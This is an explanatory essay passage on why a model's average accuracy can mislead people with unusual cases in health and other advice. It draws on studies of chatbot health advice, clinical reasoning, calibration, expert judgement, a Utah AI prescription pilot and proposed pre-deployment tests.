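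Some patients would not want their treatment to depend only on their own preferences. In many families, relatives expect to decide together, and a patient may care more about that than about any particular treatment. Prince and colleagues suggest that a predictor could also estimate how much weight the patient would give to her family's views. The predictor would have to infer this accurately from the same record it uses to predict her treatment preferences.

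### Asking while there is time

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into advance care planning, which helps people state their wishes while they still can. One reason is that a person's statement is better evidence than an inference. Another is the argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. Correctly predicting what the teacher would refuse doesn't mean she has refused it, just as correctly predicting how someone would vote doesn't cast their vote.

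A language model could explain a treatment in simpler words, describe what life might be like afterwards, or point out where a patient's instructions conflict. It could also draft a directive from the patient's records, using the same technology as the personalised predictor, but the patient would be there to correct it.

Earp and colleagues support that use but doubt that it will be enough. Decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success, and the review they cite found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Directives are often vague or do not fit the situation. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors could help when no usable directive exists, but reply that better tools could improve the directives themselves. Online planning programmes do seem to increase people's knowledge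 and the number who write something down, though this does not show that those people then get the care they wanted.

A model that helps people plan can also influence what they decide. This may have happened in the nine decisions where participants changed their minds to agree with the agent. Sim and colleagues had people record their own choice before they saw the model's suggestion, which makes such changes visible. If the teacher had planned this way, her sister could now read both answers and the teacher's reason for changing her mind.

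## When a model's average accuracy is enough to rely on its advice

A hospital choosing an AI adviser for thousands of patients can reasonably start by asking how often it is right on average. The teacher's sister has only one patient to think about, and she wants help because the decision is so far from routine. The argument against relying on the average in her position has four premises:

1. People seek advice disproportionately when their case is unusual.
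2. Models err towards the usual answer.
3. A wrong answer reads as fluently as a correct one.
4. A wrong answer costs more in an unusual case than in an ordinary one.

If all four hold, a model with an excellent average can be a poor adviser to the people who depend on it most.

### From 92% to 73%

Suppose a model is right in 95% of typical cases and 40% of unusual ones. If unusual cases make up a share $u$ of the questions, its accuracy is

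$$0.95\,(1-u) + 0.40\,u$$

The model's average accuracy is 92% on a benchmark where 5% of the cases are unusual. If 40% of the cases people bring to the model are unusual, its average accuracy drops to 73%, and 24 of the 27 mistakes in every 100 answers affect people with unusual cases.

The harm a mistake causes can matter as much as the mix of cases. We can compare the model with a doctor who is right in 88% of typical cases and 60% of unusual ones, counting a mistake in a typical case as one unit of harm.

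| Unusual cases (%) | Harm from a mistake in an unusual case | Model's harm per 100 cases | Doctor's harm per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 35 | 31 |
| 40 | 1 | 27 | 23 |
| 40 | 5 | 123 | 87 |
| 40 | 10 | 243 | 167 |

The model is more accurate than the doctor on the benchmark, 92% to 87%. But if a mistake in an unusual case does ten times as much harm as one in an ordinary case, the doctor is the better choice even for the benchmark's mix of cases. When 40% of cases are unusual, the doctor is better in every row.

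These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If a model were right in 85% of unusual cases, it would still score 91% overall when 40% of its cases were unusual, so the share of unusual cases would hardly matter. We therefore need to know how often real users have unusual cases and how much worse models do on them.

### Who asks for advice

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. General information was the most common subject in every country, making up 28–49% of the health conversations. Questions about symptoms and about existing conditions together accounted for roughly a third.

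These categories don't show how many of the cases were unusual, since most symptoms have ordinary causes. But they suggest that people take many ordinary questions to a chatbot. The premise that advice-seekers have unusual cases is probably more accurate for people who consult professionals. A solicitor charges by the hour, so a tenant with a simple question has a reason to look up the answer instead. Asking a chatbot costs almost nothing. A 40% share of unusual cases is probably too high for a general chatbot, though it could be realistic for a service that people try after the standard advice has failed.

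However, an ordinary question can come from someone for whom the usual answer is wrong, and counting unusual questions would miss these cases. For example, fasting for a day is harmless for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

### The same advice for different people

Two studies measured how much this matters by rating the same advice with and without knowledge of the person who asked. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer common questions about health and money that included no personal details. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on a combination of factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and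 then for each client.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same scale on real conversations. For 5,657 of these, they could compile a profile of lasting facts, such as illnesses and medication, from what the user had told ChatGPT earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers with and without this profile. With the profile, the share rated high-risk, meaning 3 or lower, was 13 to 17 percentage points higher, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. The high-risk share rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%.

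This and GPT-5's bias trap rate of 52% on paired medical cases both support the premise that models err towards the usual answer. The researchers also found that, in the high-risk cases they examined, the user had usually already disclosed the relevant fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT could not always draw on earlier conversations during the period they studied, so in some of these cases it lacked the fact. When the fact was in the same conversation, the model had it and still gave advice that didn't suit the user.

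The size of the effect is less certain because language models did the rating, and neither study observed whether anybody came to harm. A model that is given a list of illnesses and asked whether advice is safe for this person may report a danger whatever the list contains. Some of the drop could also be random, since an answer that first scored 7 cannot score higher the second time. The share of answers that changed from low-risk to high-risk was almost identical in all four countries, at 25–26%, although people asked about different things, so it may partly reflect a bias in the judge. Researchers could test this by giving the judge another user's profile, as with the shuffled survey predictions.

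Newer models had not solved the problem. Without the profiles, the high-risk share rose with each major version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in only two of the four countries. People may have asked the later versions harder questions, and the data end in February 2026. *HelpBench* (2026) tested advice on privacy, safety and security, and found that one in ten answers was potentially problematic or harmful, often because it did not account for the user's context.

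### Are mistakes costlier in unusual cases?

In health, a mistake often harms some people more than others. Even without the profiles, 40–48% of ChatGPT's answers about managing an existing condition were high-risk, compared with 8–12% of its answers to general health questions. These ratings combine the likelihood of harm with its severity, so they don't measure severity alone, but a wrong dose can do more damage to someone whose kidneys are failing. Someone who lives far from a clinic is also less likely to have the mistake corrected.

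Outside health, the premise is only sometimes true. A passenger who gets a wrong answer about the winter ferry loses an evening, however rare the question. Vulnerable people also don't necessarily have rare circumstances, since millions of people have diabetes or debts. The premise is easiest to defend for decisions that are hard to reverse and depend on facts about the person.

### Do models ask what makes a case different?

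A good adviser who lacks an important fact asks for it. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested whether models do this in 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, covering the first appointment, the first week in hospital and the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, the model could request findings one at a time, such as a blood count or a genetic test, before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

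The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%, and the average was 56%. Models now score above 90% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, but those questions supply all the relevant facts. Here the models had to request them. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when they often made one or two requests. As a result, many lacked the genetic results that determine the treatment.

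Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher (correlation 0.69). A stronger model may be better at both asking and diagnosing, so the correlation doesn't prove that asking more would have helped. The third round also required a more detailed diagnosis than the first, so the harder task explains part of the fall in scores.

When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, its final one was fully correct only 34% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 recovered in seven of eight such cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in all six, so the weakness does not seem to be inherent in language models. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may do better still.

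### Fluent mistakes and stated confidence

Braitsch and colleagues also graded the written reasoning of 17 models with a scale designed for doctors' notes. The reasoning averaged 8.2 out of 10, and 91% of the samples passed a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning. Fewer than half of the diagnoses across the whole test were fully correct, so much of the reasoning behind wrong or incomplete diagnoses must have passed.

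The study found a correlation of 0.56 between reasoning quality and accuracy across models, although its abstract describes the two as decorrelated. Good reasoning is therefore some evidence that a model is accurate. But a patient with one answer from one model needs to know whether that model reasons less convincingly when it is wrong, and a comparison between models doesn't show this.

A stated level of confidence could warn her if it fell when her case was unusual. Good calibration on average does not guarantee this. Suppose the model from the earlier example says it is 90% sure of every answer, and one case in eleven is unusual. It will be right in

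$$\tfrac{10}{11} \times 95\% + \tfrac{1}{11} \times 40\% = 90\%$$

of all cases. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but 50 points too high for everyone with an unusual case.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether leading models become less confident as patients become more unusual. The nearest evidence concerns how long cancer patients have to live, a question they often ask. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol short descriptions of patients with five types of cancer. The patients came from the public MSK-CHORD dataset and the Providence hospital network. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate conventional statistical model for each cancer and dataset.

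| Patients | GPT-5.6 Sol's average error (years) | Trained model's average error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MSK-CHORD | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Lung cancer, MSK-CHORD | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Lung cancer, Providence | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Pancreatic cancer, Providence | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Colorectal cancer, Providence | 7.7 | 6.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came surprisingly close in accuracy to models built for the purpose, without being trained on these patients. Its error depended heavily on the cancer and the hospital. For lung cancer, it was twice as large at Providence as in MSK-CHORD, but the trained model's error also doubled, so differences between the two sets of records probably explain most of the increase. Many patients were still alive when the records ended, so the errors are estimates.

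For every cancer in both datasets, the trained model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at identifying which of two patients would live longer. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, the trained model ordered 82% of pairs correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol ordered 75% correctly, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller average error. A patient who hears an estimate close to the average for their disease may find it reasonable without learning much about their own prognosis.

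GPT-5.6 Sol also gave probabilities of surviving for various lengths of time. These were poorly calibrated for most or all of the groups (the paper's results and discussion disagree about two of them). On average they were about right for the first three to five years and then too pessimistic, which makes them a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to plan for the next ten. Asking the model again would not have revealed the problem, because repeated estimates for the same patient typically differed by about a quarter of a year, while the average errors in the table run from two years to nearly eight.

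### Experts misjudge individuals too

The strongest objection to this caution is that the alternative is human judgment, which is not very good in unusual cases either. Relatives predict a patient's wishes correctly only about two thirds of the time. The first table assumes a doctor who is right in 60% of unusual cases, which may overstate how accurate real doctors are.

Research on expert judgement since Meehl's book supports the objection. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, experts did better in at most 5% of the 136 studies. In many of the others, the two were about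 equally accurate, but the formula was still cheaper.

However, a language model differs from that kind of formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) contrasts human judgement based on informal contemplation with a formal procedure such as an equation. A language model runs on a computer, but it learned mostly from what people have written, including experts' opinions, and nobody has fitted it to the outcomes of the decision at hand. Statisticians usually fit a formula's weights to those outcomes and use the same weights for every case. The conventional models in the survival study had this advantage, as did the regression that beat GPT-4.1-mini at predicting survey answers. The research is therefore a good reason to prefer a tested formula to a doctor's hunch, but a much weaker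 reason to prefer a chatbot to a doctor.

### When to override a formula

A person should override a formula when she has a fact that the formula lacks, she can verify it, and it nearly settles the outcome. If the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, his broken leg meets all three conditions, but an impression that he is tired of films does not.

Overriding a formula's prediction helps only when that prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. If a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a person who overrides one in five of its predictions at random reduces the accuracy to 68%.

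Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

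One likely reason is that the formula may already include a striking detail, in which case the judge counts it twice. Judges also get poor feedback. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether he would have returned for trial, so she can make the same mistake for years. People who record their overrides, and the results they can observe, can at least find out which group they belong to.

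### Asking, abstaining and passing the case on

The most obvious safeguard is for the model to ask questions before it answers. The blood-cancer cases show that models often stop asking too early, but a developer could require certain questions, such as whether the user is pregnant or takes other medicines. Required questions only work for exceptions that somebody has thought of in advance, so they can't cover every unexpected event, such as a burst pipe or a funeral.

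Giving the model personal facts is also not enough. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five to each question, either those professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. With five facts in the prompt, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4 but stayed about a point below the score for a generic user.

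Alternatively, the model can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, and pass the case to a person. How well this works depends on whether the model can tell which cases are unusual. Take 100 cases of which 40 are unusual. If the model passes on 32 of the unusual cases and 6 of the typical ones, it answers the remaining 62 with an accuracy of

$$\frac{54 \times 0.95 + 8 \times 0.40}{62} \approx 88\%$$

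If the model abstains on 38 cases at random, its accuracy stays at 73%. A model that chooses the 38 well would abstain just as often, so the abstention rate doesn't show whether the safeguard works. The model that chooses well also leaves the person with 32 unusual cases out of 38, and whether the patients are better off depends on her accuracy on those 32.

A person who has seen the model's answer is no longer an independent check. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studies a natural experiment in which some bail cases came with an algorithm's recommendation and others did not. She finds that in borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can more easily defend releasing someone who later reoffends if the algorithm recommended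 it.

Doctors may be susceptible to something similar. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who were hard to diagnose. With an AI assistant on the screen, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions 75% of the time, compared with 62% without it. That is a real benefit, but the unassisted doctors were not allowed reference works, and the paper lists the company that makes the assistant as an author affiliation.

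When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched one of those suggestions 56% of the time if they could see them and 39% of the time if they could not. With so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance. But even without seeing the suggestions, the doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant, and a second opinion is less useful when the same features of a case mislead both advisers.

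### Acne in Utah

Another safeguard is to restrict the task so that few unusual cases reach the model. If screening reduces their share from 40% to 5%, the model's accuracy in the first example rises from 73% to 92%.

In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for skin treatments. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes.

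According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the company will loosen the oversight in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
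| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before the end of December.

The legal terms add some protection. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause, and it may not imply that the state endorses its product. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign before such a pilot can go ahead, according to the office's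 *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The targets for moving on are averages, though, so they can hide mistakes about unusual patients. If the AI was wrong about five unusual patients among the first 100 and right about the rest, it would still reach 95% agreement. The physicians would catch those five mistakes in the first stage, but they could miss similar ones in the third, where a mistake that leads to no side effect or escalation has only a 10% chance of review. The absence of serious adverse events also does little to rule out rare reactions. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a probability of $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, of not occurring among 500 patients.

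The pilot is reasonable mainly because it covers acne, where treatments are well understood and mistakes are seldom dangerous. Its weak point is the screening, which relies on what patients disclose. For instance, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, which a face scan cannot detect.

The same stages would be much less reassuring for a more dangerous task. Utah already had a pilot in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Although a renewal looks simpler than a first prescription, the model has to find out whether the patient's health has changed since a doctor last saw her.

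### Tests before deployment

Average accuracy is enough when the test cases resemble the cases that users will bring, and when a mistake costs about the same whoever it affects. It can also be enough when the buyer cares only about the total, as a charity does when it chooses whom to write to first. For other uses, a buyer or regulator could require the following tests:

1. Collect real questions from the intended users, have experts identify the unusual ones, and report the model's accuracy on typical and unusual cases separately. Anyone can then recalculate the average for a different mix of cases or different costs.
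2. Give the model pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, and count how often it gets both right. The pairs should include ordinary cases that merely look exceptional.
3. Leave the decisive fact out of the prompt, and check whether the model asks for it or answers anyway.
4. Report the model's stated confidence and its rate of abstention for typical and unusual cases separately.
5. Have experts rate the same advice with the user's circumstances, without them, and with another user's circumstances.
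6. Compare the model with what people would otherwise use, such as a simple formula, a professional, or a professional who can see the model's answer.

When a model predicts what a particular person will do or want, testers should include the item-mean baseline in the comparison and also swap people's records. If the prediction could influence a decision about war, even these tests would not amount to the safety case that Matlin and Riedl want for wargames.

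A benchmark needs enough unusual cases to measure a model's accuracy on them. If 5% of the cases in a 1,000-case benchmark are unusual, there are only 50 of them, and a measured accuracy of 40% on those cases could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. With 400 unusual cases, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. A random sample would need about 8,000 cases to include that many, so testers will have to look for unusual cases deliberately.

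Testing should continue after launch, since users may bring cases the test didn't cover. A reviewer who can check only 10% of the answers will find more mistakes if she picks some of them for being unusual than if she samples entirely at random. She still needs to choose the rest at random, because she can't pick out unusual cases that look ordinary, such as a lodger's question that reads like any other tenant's.
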